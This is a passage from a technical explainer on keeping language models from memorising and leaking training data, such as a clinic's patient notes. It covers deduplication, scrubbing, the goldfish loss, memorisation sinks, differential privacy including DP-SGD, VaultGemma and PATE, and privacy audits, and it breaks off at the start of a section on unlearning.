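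*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes an exact method and an approximate one for finding duplicated text. The exact method looks for stretches of at least 50 tokens that occur more than once. It joins all the documents into one long text and sorts every position in it by the text that follows. This puts repeated stretches next to each other, so the software doesn't have to compare every pair of documents.

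The approximate method looks for whole documents that are nearly the same. It cuts each document into short overlapping pieces and measures similarity as the number of pieces two documents share, divided by the number of different pieces in both together. To save time, a technique called MinHash first computes a short fingerprint of each document, and the software considers only pairs whose fingerprints partly match. In *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), a fingerprint has 20 groups of 13 values, and two documents match if all the values in at least one group agree. For documents with similarity S, the chance of a match is

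$$P=1-(1-S^{13})^{20}$$

| Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3% |
| 70% | 18% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 99.7% |

Two notes that are 70% similar would therefore usually both stay in the training data. A looser setting would catch more such pairs but also delete more notes that only look alike. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) runs MinHash and then compares the tokens and their order more closely, but its developers still accept some wrong deletions for speed.

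Lee and colleagues applied both methods to C4, a large collection of web pages in which one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times. The exact method marked about 7% of the tokens as repeats. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and had each generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the generated tokens were in copied passages of at least 50 tokens. With deduplicated data, the figure was between 0.1% and 0.2%, and the models predicted ordinary text at least as well.

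Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from each of two of these models. The original model's output contained 1.4 million different training passages, and the deduplicated model's contained 68,000. But the best of three membership inference tests worked almost equally well on both, scoring 0.88 on the original and 0.87 on the deduplicated model, where 0.5 is chance. Deduplication makes a model less likely to reproduce a passage, but someone who already has the passage may still be able to tell that it was in the training data.

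Carlini and colleagues found that deduplication reduced memorisation of passages with up to about 100 copies, but not of those with more, probably because enough near-copies remained in the data.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested how near-copies affect memorisation. They planted 100-token sequences in books and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. Their membership test scored 0.59 for sequences planted once and 0.90 for sequences planted ten times. When they changed four tokens in each repeat, the score was still 0.87. A search for 50-token matches can miss such copies if the changes are evenly spaced. In The Pile, a widely used training collection, almost 30% of the repeated sequences had at least one near-copy with at most four changed tokens.

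Clinic notes probably contain many near-copies, because doctors often paste in the previous visit's paragraph and change a date or a dose. Deduplication would also miss forty notes that each mention Mrs Lindqvist's dialysis in different words. Even if the collection has no duplicates, training on it several times repeats every note. In Kandpal and colleagues' tests, doubling the number of passes over the data roughly tripled how often a model regenerated its training text.

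### Removing personal data and credentials

Scrubbing software searches the training data for details such as names, addresses and phone numbers, then deletes them or replaces them with placeholders such as "[NAME]". Email addresses are easy to find because they have a regular form, but places and names are harder. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) tested scrubbing software that missed nearly half the mentions of locations and masked some medication quantities because they looked like dates of birth. Missed addresses stay in the training data, and masked doses could teach the clinic's assistant to write letters that leave out the dose.

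*Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) deals with email addresses that occur repeatedly in a dataset. Its baseline deletes the examples that contain a repeated address, along with everything else in them. The paper's method reduces the repetition but keeps the dataset the same size.

The canary tests showed that the clinic would have to scrub both the doctors' rough notes and the finished letters. Even if it removed every name, the medical histories would remain, and a note about the harbour master's dialysis would identify the patient if the town has only one harbour master.

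Software can check a password or an access key more reliably than a name because it can try to log in with it. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, ran this check on every public dataset on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and training data. He published the results in June for Truffle Security, which sells software that detects leaked secrets and so benefits from such findings. The scan found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets, including 8,594 database logins, 8,557 keys to Google cloud accounts and 223 GitHub tokens that could change the code in their owners' repositories.

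Many of the databases seemed to belong to tutorials and side projects, so the total overstates the number of serious leaks. The scan examined datasets, not models, so it doesn't show that any model memorised the keys. Still, it shows that many publishers of training data fail to remove credentials, which are among the easier secrets to recognise.

One working key came from a chatbot conversation. Somebody had pasted in code that contained the key, and a public collection of chats included the conversation. Ayrey found about 18 copies. The owner can cancel the key, but a developer who combined several of these datasets could train on it many times, even if no single dataset contained duplicates.

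### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Training works by reducing the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, leave some tokens out of this calculation. Their goldfish loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_i G_i\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

where $G_i$ is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for one that doesn't, and $|G|$ is the number that count.

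If each word in "The nurse moved Mrs Lindqvist's dialysis to Tuesday at noon" is one token, a loss that skips every fourth token leaves out "Mrs" and "Tuesday". The model still reads both words when it predicts later ones, but the training doesn't teach it to produce them at those points.

Suppose after many repetitions the model gives each of the other eight words a probability of 0.99. It predicts the two skipped words from its general knowledge, with a probability of, say, 0.5 for "Mrs" and 0.2 for "Tuesday". Its chance of reproducing the whole sentence is then $0.99^8\times0.5\times0.2$, or about 9%. With the ordinary loss it would be $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. But the model has still learned to write "dialysis" after "Mrs Lindqvist's", the part she would most want to keep private.

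The method protects long passages much better than short ones, such as a diagnosis or a phone number. In an example from Hans and colleagues, the loss skips a third of the tokens, and the model gives probabilities of 0.999 to trained tokens and 0.95 to skipped ones. The chance of reproducing 256 tokens falls from 77% to 1%, but for 16 tokens it falls only from 98% to 75%.

If each copy of a passage had different gaps, the model could learn the whole passage from several copies. The software therefore uses the tokens just before each token (Hans and colleagues suggest 13) to determine whether to skip it, so identical passages get the same gaps. Near-copies can still get different gaps, so they are a problem here as well as in deduplication.

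Hans and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B 100 times over on 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorised 84 of them with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss, which left a quarter of the tokens out of the loss calculation. They also trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 passages repeated 50 times each. With the goldfish loss, it reproduced about as much of these passages as a model that had never seen them.

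Training takes more compute when tokens are skipped. With a quarter of them skipped, the model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. Membership inference also remains possible, and one test still identified over 60% of the training passages at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) later tested larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and skipped only 2% of the tokens. After 128 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary loss continued most test passages almost word for word, with overlap scores above 0.95. With the goldfish loss, the scores stayed below 0.4 and the models did about as well on ordinary benchmarks. *Apertus* (2025) used the goldfish loss to pretrain a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, so the method is practical at a large scale.

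### Storing memorised text in removable neurons

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) let a model memorise repeated text but try to confine what it memorises to neurons (small units of the network) that they can delete after training.

They first tried a simple division, in which repeated passages adjusted one set of neurons (the memorisation neurons) and all other text adjusted the rest (the general neurons). The model learned less well, because the general neurons, which were the majority, learned nothing from the repeated passages. The general neurons also came to rely on the memorisation neurons during training, so deleting the memorisation neurons made the model worse.

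In the method the researchers settled on, 70% of the neurons in certain layers process all text. Each passage also switches on its own selection from the remaining 30%, called memorisation sinks, and this selection is the same for every copy of the passage. What the shared neurons memorise about one passage tends to fade while they train on others. The sinks for that passage are mostly switched off in the meantime, so they keep what they memorised. Once training ends, the researchers delete all the sinks.

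Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens, which is very small by current standards. The data was mostly web text, with some repeated children's stories. An ordinary model predicted the repeated stories far better than new ones of the same kind. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of that gap, and the model still predicted new stories about as well as the ordinary one. Some memorisation therefore remained in the shared neurons, and they haven't tested how much of it a deliberate attack could extract.

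The software also has to recognise copies of the same passage. The method still worked when 10% of the repeats had the wrong label, but worked much less well at 50%. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that other labels, such as the source or topic of a text, could work. The clinic might label notes by patient, so that all of Mrs Lindqvist's notes share sinks, but the experiments covered only repeated passages.

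### A separate module for each data owner

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) separates training data by owner. Each owner copies a shared public model, freezes the copy's weights, and trains an extra module on its own data. The owners then contribute their modules to a combined model without handing over the data. A component called a router chooses which modules to use for each token. If an owner withdraws, the operator removes that owner's module and, with it, what the module learned.

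For their test, Shi and colleagues started with a public model that had 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. They added seven modules for material such as news, code and academic papers, each trained on 50 billion tokens, which brought the total to 37 billion parameters. The average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 to 52.4. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on other tasks.

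A module can still leak its training data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues took the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and gave each model ten attempts to continue each document. They extracted 1.6% of the documents from a model trained on the mathematics data alone, 0.7% from the combined model, and 0.1% from the public model, which was not trained on them. They recommend that owners of private data train their modules with differential privacy.

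A separate memory component can even make training text easier to extract. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) compares one with a model trained on the same biology data in the usual way. Given the first eight tokens of an answer, the memory component reproduced the next 16 exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for the ordinary model. When the researchers instead hid a four-word phrase, the memory component reproduced it in 56.5% of cases and the ordinary model in 22.6%.

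A module for each owner would let the clinic withdraw from a model it shared with several hospitals. If only Mrs Lindqvist wanted her data removed, the clinic would have to retrain its module without her notes.

### Removing the most exposed examples

The clinic might test its model, delete the notes that are easiest to detect or extract, and train again on the rest. This assumes the notes that looked safe in the test will stay safe after retraining.

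Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, tested this assumption on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled images. They trained many models on random halves of the data and measured how easily membership inference detected each image. At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 images outside the training set, the test detected 1.5% of all training images but only 0.1% of the 45,000 least exposed. They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed images and trained new models. The test now detected 0.6% of the remaining 45,000, about six times the earlier rate, although these images had looked safe before the deletion.

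The most likely explanation for the result is that an unusual image is less exposed when the data contains others like it. Measurement error, the smaller dataset, duplicate images and limited space in the model didn't explain the result. For ten of the newly exposed images, deleting just 25 related images produced more than half of the increase. If the clinic deleted the notes of two patients with a rare disease, a third patient with a similar history might stand out more.

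In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found related effects in language models. They inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on it. When they gave the model 25,000 short prompts from unrelated web pages, it output some of the addresses. They deleted those addresses from the training text, repeated the fine-tuning from the start, and used the same prompts again. The model then output other addresses. After four rounds the prompts produced no more, though different prompts might still have found some. Retraining without deleting anything exposed fewer new addresses, so chance alone doesn't explain the effect.

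Later training can expose old data too. Borkar and colleagues found that some addresses could not be extracted just after the model had seen them but could be after further training. These made up as much as a third of the memorised addresses. New text with similar names usually triggered the change. When the researchers removed the overlapping text and repeated that stage of training, 167 of 177 such addresses could no longer be extracted. They saw similar trends in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B.

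Adding data had a large effect as well. With random sampling, the researchers extracted 57 addresses from a model trained on half the collection and 283 from one trained on all of it. The extra data also made addresses already in the training set up to about 7.5 times easier to extract.

The clinic therefore has to repeat the extraction tests on the notes from all eleven years if it fine-tunes its model on next year's notes. It also has to repeat them after deleting a patient's notes and retraining, because the deletion may expose another patient's notes.

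## Training and answering with differential privacy

The methods so far can make leaks rarer, but the clinic has to measure the result by running attacks, and it may not try the right ones. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data, such as one patient's notes, can change the distribution of a system's outputs. The limit holds against every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. However, training with differential privacy takes more computing power and usually produces a weaker model.

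### The definition

Suppose the clinic could train its model twice, once with Mrs Lindqvist's notes and once without them. Training involves random choices, so each attempt could end in many different models. Under differential privacy, any outcome has to be nearly as likely without her notes as with them. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, state the condition for a randomised procedure M as

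$$\Pr[M(d)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S]+\delta$$

This must hold for every set S of outcomes and every pair of neighbouring datasets d and d′, which differ only in that one has an entry the other lacks. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit, and Abadi and colleagues prefer to keep it below one divided by the number of entries.

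If ε = 2 and we ignore δ, studying the model can multiply an observer's odds that it trained on her notes by at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. An observer who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, can end at odds of at most 7.4 to 1, or 88%. An insurer who knows only that 5% of the town's residents are patients starts at 5% and can reach at most 28%.

| ε | Highest final belief, starting from 50% | Starting from 5% |
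|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.9% |

The same factor limits membership inference. The share of patients that a test correctly flags can be at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the share of other people it wrongly flags. With ε = 2, the test imagined earlier, which flags 60% of the clinic's patients and 10% of everybody else, would still be possible. With ε = 1, a test with the same false alarm rate could flag at most 27% of the patients.

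How well a given ε protects a secret also depends on how many possible values the secret has. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) illustrates this with a method proposed in 1965 for asking people embarrassing yes-or-no questions. Each person flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and let the second flip decide the answer. The recorded answer is true 75% of the time, so it is three times as likely to be true as false, and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If people pick one of 3,790 emoji instead, a similar procedure with the same ε records the true one only 0.08% of the time. Raising that to 75% takes an ε of about 9.3, at which a yes-or-no answer would be true 99.99% of the time. The clinic therefore needs a much smaller ε to hide whether someone is a patient than to hide a phone number.

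Nothing that anyone later does with the model can weaken the guarantee, unless they use the original notes again. If the clinic trains on the same notes twice, it can add the two values of ε to get a limit for both models together. The limit for Mrs Lindqvist holds whatever the other records contain, so removing other patients' records can't raise her risk above it. Retraining after the removal, however, uses more of the privacy budget.

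Differential privacy doesn't stop a model from learning general facts. A model may learn from hundreds of patients that three blocked mornings a week usually mean dialysis, and someone could apply that to Mrs Lindqvist even if the clinic had left her notes out of the training data. Differential privacy also doesn't determine whether a disclosure is appropriate, which is the subject of contextual integrity.

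### Whose data counts as one unit

The promise depends on what counts as one entry. It could be a sequence of tokens, a document or everything about a person. Suppose ε is 2 for each sequence, and five sequences mention Mrs Lindqvist's dialysis. Removing them one at a time can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of $e^2$ each time, so for all five together the limit is

$$(e^{2})^{5}=e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$$

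An observer who was 50% sure could then become 99.995% sure. The model may reveal far less, but a guarantee of ε = 10 rules out almost nothing. With forty notes, ε would be 80.

The clinic should therefore treat all of a patient's notes as one unit. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) develops training methods that protect all of a user's data together. The methods can handle data from several hundred thousand people, on models with several hundred million parameters. The clinic has only about 5,000 patients, which makes it harder to hide any one of them. If a doctor wrote in the daughter's file that her mother is on dialysis, that sentence would still fall outside the mother's unit because it belongs to the daughter's.

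### One step of private training

Most private training uses DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. For each example, the software calculates a gradient, which is a list of numbers describing how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on that example. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Abadi and colleagues' version works as follows:

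1. **Sample.** The software includes each of the N examples in the batch with the same small probability, L/N, so a batch has about L examples.
2. **Clip.** It calculates a separate gradient for every example and shortens any that is longer than a limit C.
3. **Average and add noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every number in the total, and divides by L.
4. **Update.** It adjusts the weights using the noisy average.
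5. **Account.** A program called a privacy accountant updates the total ε and δ spent so far.

In symbols, where $g_i$ is the gradient of example i and σ is the noise multiplier,

$$\bar g_i=\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)},\qquad \tilde g=\frac1L\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big)$$

Suppose a model has just two weights, the batch contains two notes, and C and σ are both 1. The first note is unusual and has the gradient (3, 4), with length 5. Clipping divides it by 5, giving (0.6, 0.8). The second has the gradient (0.3, −0.4), with length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The total is (0.9, 0.4). If the noise happens to be (−0.5, 0.8), the noisy total is (0.4, 1.2) and the average is (0.2, 0.6).

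Without clipping or noise, the average would have been (1.65, 1.8), mostly because of the first note. Clipping prevents any one note from moving the total by more than 1, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size fairly well. But with only two notes, the noise also hides much of what the model should have learned.

The accountant matters because training takes thousands of steps. Adding up the worst case for every step would give a huge ε, which overstates the privacy loss because most steps don't use any given example and the noise in different steps is independent. Abadi and colleagues work out a case with 10,000 steps that each sample 1% of the data, a noise multiplier of 4 and δ of 0.00001. The best earlier theorem gave ε = 9.34, while their method, the moments accountant, proved a tighter bound of 1.26 for the same training.

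*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, covers several later accountants. It also warns that the results of DP-SGD are very sensitive to settings such as the clipping limit, learning rate and batch size. The clinic can't freely experiment with these settings, because each trial on the real notes uses up some of its privacy budget.

### Why batches get so large

Private training uses very large batches because they reduce the noise in the average gradient. If the batch had 2,000 notes instead of two, half of each kind, the average of the clipped gradients would still be (0.45, 0.2). The software adds the noise only once per batch and would divide it by 2,000 instead of two, so the noise's typical size in the average would fall from 0.5 to 0.0005.

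The improvement has limits. A larger batch includes each note more often, so at some point the software has to add more noise to keep the same ε. Larger batches also require more computation, and clipping adds to it because the software has to process each example's gradient separately. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022) identifies clipping as the bottleneck and the computation needed to add noise as negligible.

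McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute, which they estimate as

$$\text{compute}\approx 6\times\text{parameters}\times\text{batch size}\times\text{sequence length}\times\text{steps}$$

Enlarging the batch without more compute requires shrinking the model or taking fewer steps. McKenna and colleagues trained models with between 4.5 and 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, using 18 levels of noise, and used the results to predict the best combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps. With $10^{22}$ operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Developers usually train on about 20 tokens per parameter, but for ε between 1 and 10 the best ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000.

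More computation also stops helping after a while. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the predicted improvement beyond about $10^{20}$ operations is almost zero. Further improvement requires data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee. These predictions are for pretraining, not fine-tuning, so the figures don't transfer directly to the clinic, but its data would still be limited to 5,000 patients however fast its computers were.

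### VaultGemma

Google applied these results to VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model it released in September 2025. It was then the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy, and no larger one appears to have come out since.

Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes training a model on the 13 trillion tokens used for the Gemma 2 models, split into sequences of 1,024 tokens. Training ran for 100,000 steps with an average of about 518,000 sequences per batch, which comes to some 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter. The scaling laws predicted the final loss to within 1%.

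The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. Some documents appeared in the training mixture up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit, so ε is 14 for a sequence with seven copies.

In *VaultGemma*, a post on Google's research blog, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but that it can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain. The first claim is a little stronger than the mathematics supports, since ε = 2 still allows an observer's confidence to rise from 50% to 88%. They also write that protection per user would be better wherever developers know which data belongs to whom.

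Google's test of memorisation supports the more optimistic account. Google ran the usual test for discoverable extraction, giving the model 50-token openings from about a million training passages and checking whether it produced the next 50 tokens. The model reproduced none of the continuations, either exactly or to within 10%, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some.

However, most of those passages probably appeared only once, and models rarely memorise such text anyway. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested models on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in The Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, the figures for VaultGemma and Gemma 2 rose to 9.8% and 13.6%. In one case, VaultGemma completed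 a SHA-1 hash, a long string of seemingly random characters, when given half of it.

Diwan and colleagues couldn't check whether these passages were in VaultGemma's training data, but a model is very unlikely to produce half a hash correctly by chance. Google's guarantee becomes weak for text with many copies, so the result doesn't contradict it. Deduplication is therefore still worth doing before private training.

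VaultGemma is also much less capable than ordinary models of its size. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on general knowledge questions (TriviaQA), easy school science questions (ARC-E) and a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag).

| Model | TriviaQA | ARC-E | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 11.2 | 51.8 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 39.8 | 71.3 | 61.0 |
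| GPT-2 1.5B | 6.0 | 51.1 | 47.9 |

Google estimates the gap at about five years of progress, since GPT-2 dates from 2019. Differential privacy may not explain all of the difference from Gemma 3, which is newer and has a newer training recipe.

### A minimum amount of noise

Developers would like to add less noise, but there is a limit to how little can still give a meaningful guarantee. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, calculated one in January. They considered an attacker who has to decide whether a particular example was in the training data. If α is the rate of false alarms and β the rate of misses, random guessing gives α + β = 1. For one pass through the data in M steps, they proved, apart from a tiny correction, that

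$$\sigma\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha+\beta\le\frac12+\frac{1}{4\sqrt{\pi\ln M}}$$

If the noise multiplier is below the first limit, some attacker does much better than guessing. With 390 steps, the limit is 0.29, and below it that attacker's two error rates add up to at most about 0.56. The limit falls very slowly as the number of steps, M, grows, and is still 0.17 at 23 million steps.

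Ertan and van Dijk then trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with exactly this much noise. With batches of 128 and 25 passes through the data, accuracy was 43.4%, compared with 82.2% without clipping or noise. With batches of 512, accuracy rose to 61.9%, compared with 79.5% without clipping or noise. On a task of sorting news articles by topic, noise at the limit reduced accuracy from 91.4% to 82.6%.

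Noise at the limit also doesn't give good protection. In the CIFAR-10 case with batches of 128, ε was at least 19.5 after one pass and 219 after 25 passes. A single-digit ε requires more noise, and larger batches to compensate for it. VaultGemma was trained this way, with a noise multiplier of 0.61.

The proof assumes a worst-case attacker, who sees every noisy update during training and may know everything about the data except whether it includes the one example. A patient who emails the clinic's assistant sees only a few answers from the finished model. Ertan and van Dijk regard the result as a limit on what can be certified under this strict definition and don't conclude that private training is hopeless. They chose most training settings without noise, so careful tuning might have recovered some accuracy.

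Their paper also notes that many developers shuffle their data and divide it into fixed batches, but calculate ε as if they had sampled each example independently. Shuffling can give weaker protection than independent sampling, so the ε they report may be too low. VaultGemma's developers sampled in a way that matched their calculation.

### Facts that the noise drowns out

A model that hasn't learned a fact may invent one instead. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned the open model GPT-J 6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI and 231 about science that were too recent to be in its pretraining data. They then gave the model an article's title, had it write the text, and used another model to check what percentage of its claims the real article supported.

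| Fine-tuning | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Without differential privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

The differences are modest, and the drop for the AI articles at ε = 16 could be due to chance. But private fine-tuning lost most of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. Human judges who checked 30 pairs of AI articles found a larger gap. In the better half of the articles, the source supported 54% of the claims from the ordinary model and 32% of those from the private one.

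Private pretraining had a stronger effect. On the science articles, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which has more parameters but was trained on the same data. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it is older than the articles.

Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning spreads a model's probabilities over more tokens, including wrong ones. They also measured how often a fact has to appear before a private model learns it, by training GPT-2 for 15 passes over invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none.

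A private model that fills in a missing drug dose from memory would therefore be dangerous. The clinic wanted fine-tuning mainly for its doctors' style and abbreviations, which occur in thousands of notes from different patients. It can fetch the facts from current records. Learning style seems a much better use of private training than learning facts, though Ramesh and colleagues didn't test a model that had the correct facts in its context.

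### The dispute over public pretraining

Because private pretraining is so demanding, many developers take a model that someone else trained on public text in the usual way, and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-J this way did little harm to its existing knowledge. McKenna and colleagues cite a series of studies in which private fine-tuning performed well.

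The case for applying differential privacy only to fine-tuning is that an organisation protects the data it is responsible for. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a talk about Google's software for private training, defines the task as protecting a specific fine-tuning dataset from extraction. For the clinic, that dataset is ten years of patient notes. The clinic didn't collect the web pages used to train the original model and can't remove them.

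The VaultGemma report argues that applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning can create "a false sense of security". The original model may have memorised personal data from the web, and private fine-tuning doesn't erase it. People may also assume that "private" describes the whole model.

Cyffers adds that the separation between public and private data is often artificial. For example, researchers have pretrained image models on one collection and reported good private results on another that overlaps with it. If a supposedly private example was also in the pretraining data, the reported ε leaves out part of its exposure. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) examines this by attacking privately fine-tuned models whose fine-tuning data overlaps with the pretraining data to different degrees. Cyffers also objects that the approach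 favours models too large for people to run themselves, so they have to send their private data to a company.

The two sides agree on the mathematics and mostly disagree about what developers should call private. Private fine-tuning suits the clinic fairly well because its notes were never on the web, but the clinic would still have to state that ε applies only to those notes. If Mrs Lindqvist once wrote about her dialysis on a public forum, the original model may already contain that information, and no amount of noise added during fine-tuning would remove it.

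### Protecting the answers

The clinic could also train the system without noise and add noise each time it answers, which researchers call private prediction. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues developed the best-known method, PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles).

Suppose the clinic divides its 5,000 patients into 50 groups and trains a separate model on each group's notes. When an email arrives, each model votes on whether it concerns a booking, a bill or a medical question. The count is 46 to 3 to 1. The software adds random noise to each count and reports only the category with the highest noisy count. Mrs Lindqvist's notes helped train only one model, so removing them could move at most one vote. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 4, each answer has ε = 0.5.

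With such a clear majority, the noise would change the result only about once in 10,000 times. If two categories had 26 and 24 votes, the one with fewer votes would win 38% of the time. The method therefore works well for patterns that many patients share and, as it should, badly for anything that only a few models have learned.

Every answer uses up some of the privacy budget. If the clinic allows a total of ε = 10 and adds up the ε of each answer, it can sort 20 emails. Better accounting allows more, especially when the models mostly agree, but the number is still finite. Writing text uses the budget much faster because the models have to vote on every token. With simple addition, the same budget would cover only 20 tokens, enough for a very short letter.

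PATE avoids this by using the votes to train a new model. The clinic would use its budget to label a limited number of emails that contain no private data, then train the new model on those labels. That model can answer without limit, since it never uses the patients' notes. The 50 original models have no such protection, so the clinic would have to keep them secret or delete them.

Another approach changes the probabilities from which a model picks its next token. In a crude version, the software uses the fine-tuned model half the time and otherwise picks any of 100,000 tokens at random. Every token then has a probability between 0.000005 and 0.500005, whatever the notes contain. The ratio of the highest to the lowest is about 100,000, so ε is 11.5 for a single token. Half the text would be nonsense, but blending the fine-tuned model's probabilities with those of a public model instead gives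 much more readable text. DP-Fusion does something similar for secrets in a prompt.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) sets the noise according to how much several models disagree. If they all predict the same next token, their answer depends little on any one part of the data and needs little noise. Unlike differential privacy, which covers the worst case for every possible dataset, PAC privacy limits what an attacker can infer about data drawn from a known distribution.

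Private training uses its privacy budget once, and the model can then answer any number of questions. This makes it the better choice for an assistant that writes letters all day. Private prediction suits a system that gives a few short answers.

### Checking the guarantee with an audit

A programming mistake can invalidate the calculated ε, for example if the software clips the average gradient instead of each example's gradient. An audit looks for such mistakes by attacking the trained model. It relies on the limit for membership tests, turned round:

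$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\text{correct detections}-\delta}{\text{false alarms}}$$

Suppose a clinic claims ε = 2 per patient. To test the claim, an auditor invents a patient as a canary and trains many models with her notes and many without. If a test detects her in 40% of the models trained with her notes and raises a false alarm for 2% of the others, the ratio of the two rates is 20. ε must then be at least ln 20, or about 3, so the claim is false.

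The auditor also has to allow for chance. Suppose there are 100 models in each group, and the test gets all 200 right. The formula then gives an infinite ε, but with only 100 models per group, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6%, so at 95% confidence the auditor can conclude only that ε is at least 3.3. Showing that ε is at least 10 would take many thousands of training runs, which is infeasible for a large model.

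A newer kind of audit needs only one training run. The auditor invents 1,000 patients, flips a coin for each to decide whether to include her notes, trains the model once, and then guesses whose notes were included. If the claim of ε = 2 is true and δ is negligible, each guess has at most an 88% chance of being right, so the auditor should get at most about 881 right. If 950 are right, ε is at least about 2.7. This audit takes far less computation than the older kind, but adding hundreds of invented patients to 5,000 real ones could make the model worse, so the clinic may prefer to audit a copy that it never uses.

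An audit gives a lower limit on ε, and the accountant gives an upper limit. If the clinic's accountant gives 2 and an audit finds at least 0.4, the true ε could be anywhere between them, and a better attack might raise the lower limit. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) looks for lower limits for DP-SGD by giving attackers different powers, such as seeing only the finished model or seeing every update. Cyffers values audits partly because they connect an abstract ε to what known attacks can achieve.

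A poorly chosen canary can make an audit falsely reassuring. The earlier canary tests showed that a model may barely learn a code in one position and learn it almost perfectly in another. The invented patients should therefore appear in both the doctors' rough notes and the finished letters, with as many notes as a long-standing real patient has. The clinic promised to protect each patient, and an invented patient with a single note would only test whether that note is protected.

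## Removing or blocking memorised content after training

Suppose Mrs Lindqvist leaves the clinic and asks it to delete everything it holds about her. The clinic can easily delete her file, but her notes have affected the weights of its fine-tuned model. The proposed remedy is unlearning, or changing a trained model so that it behaves as if some data had not been in its training set. Researchers use the term for several different results.

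### Influence, knowledge and output

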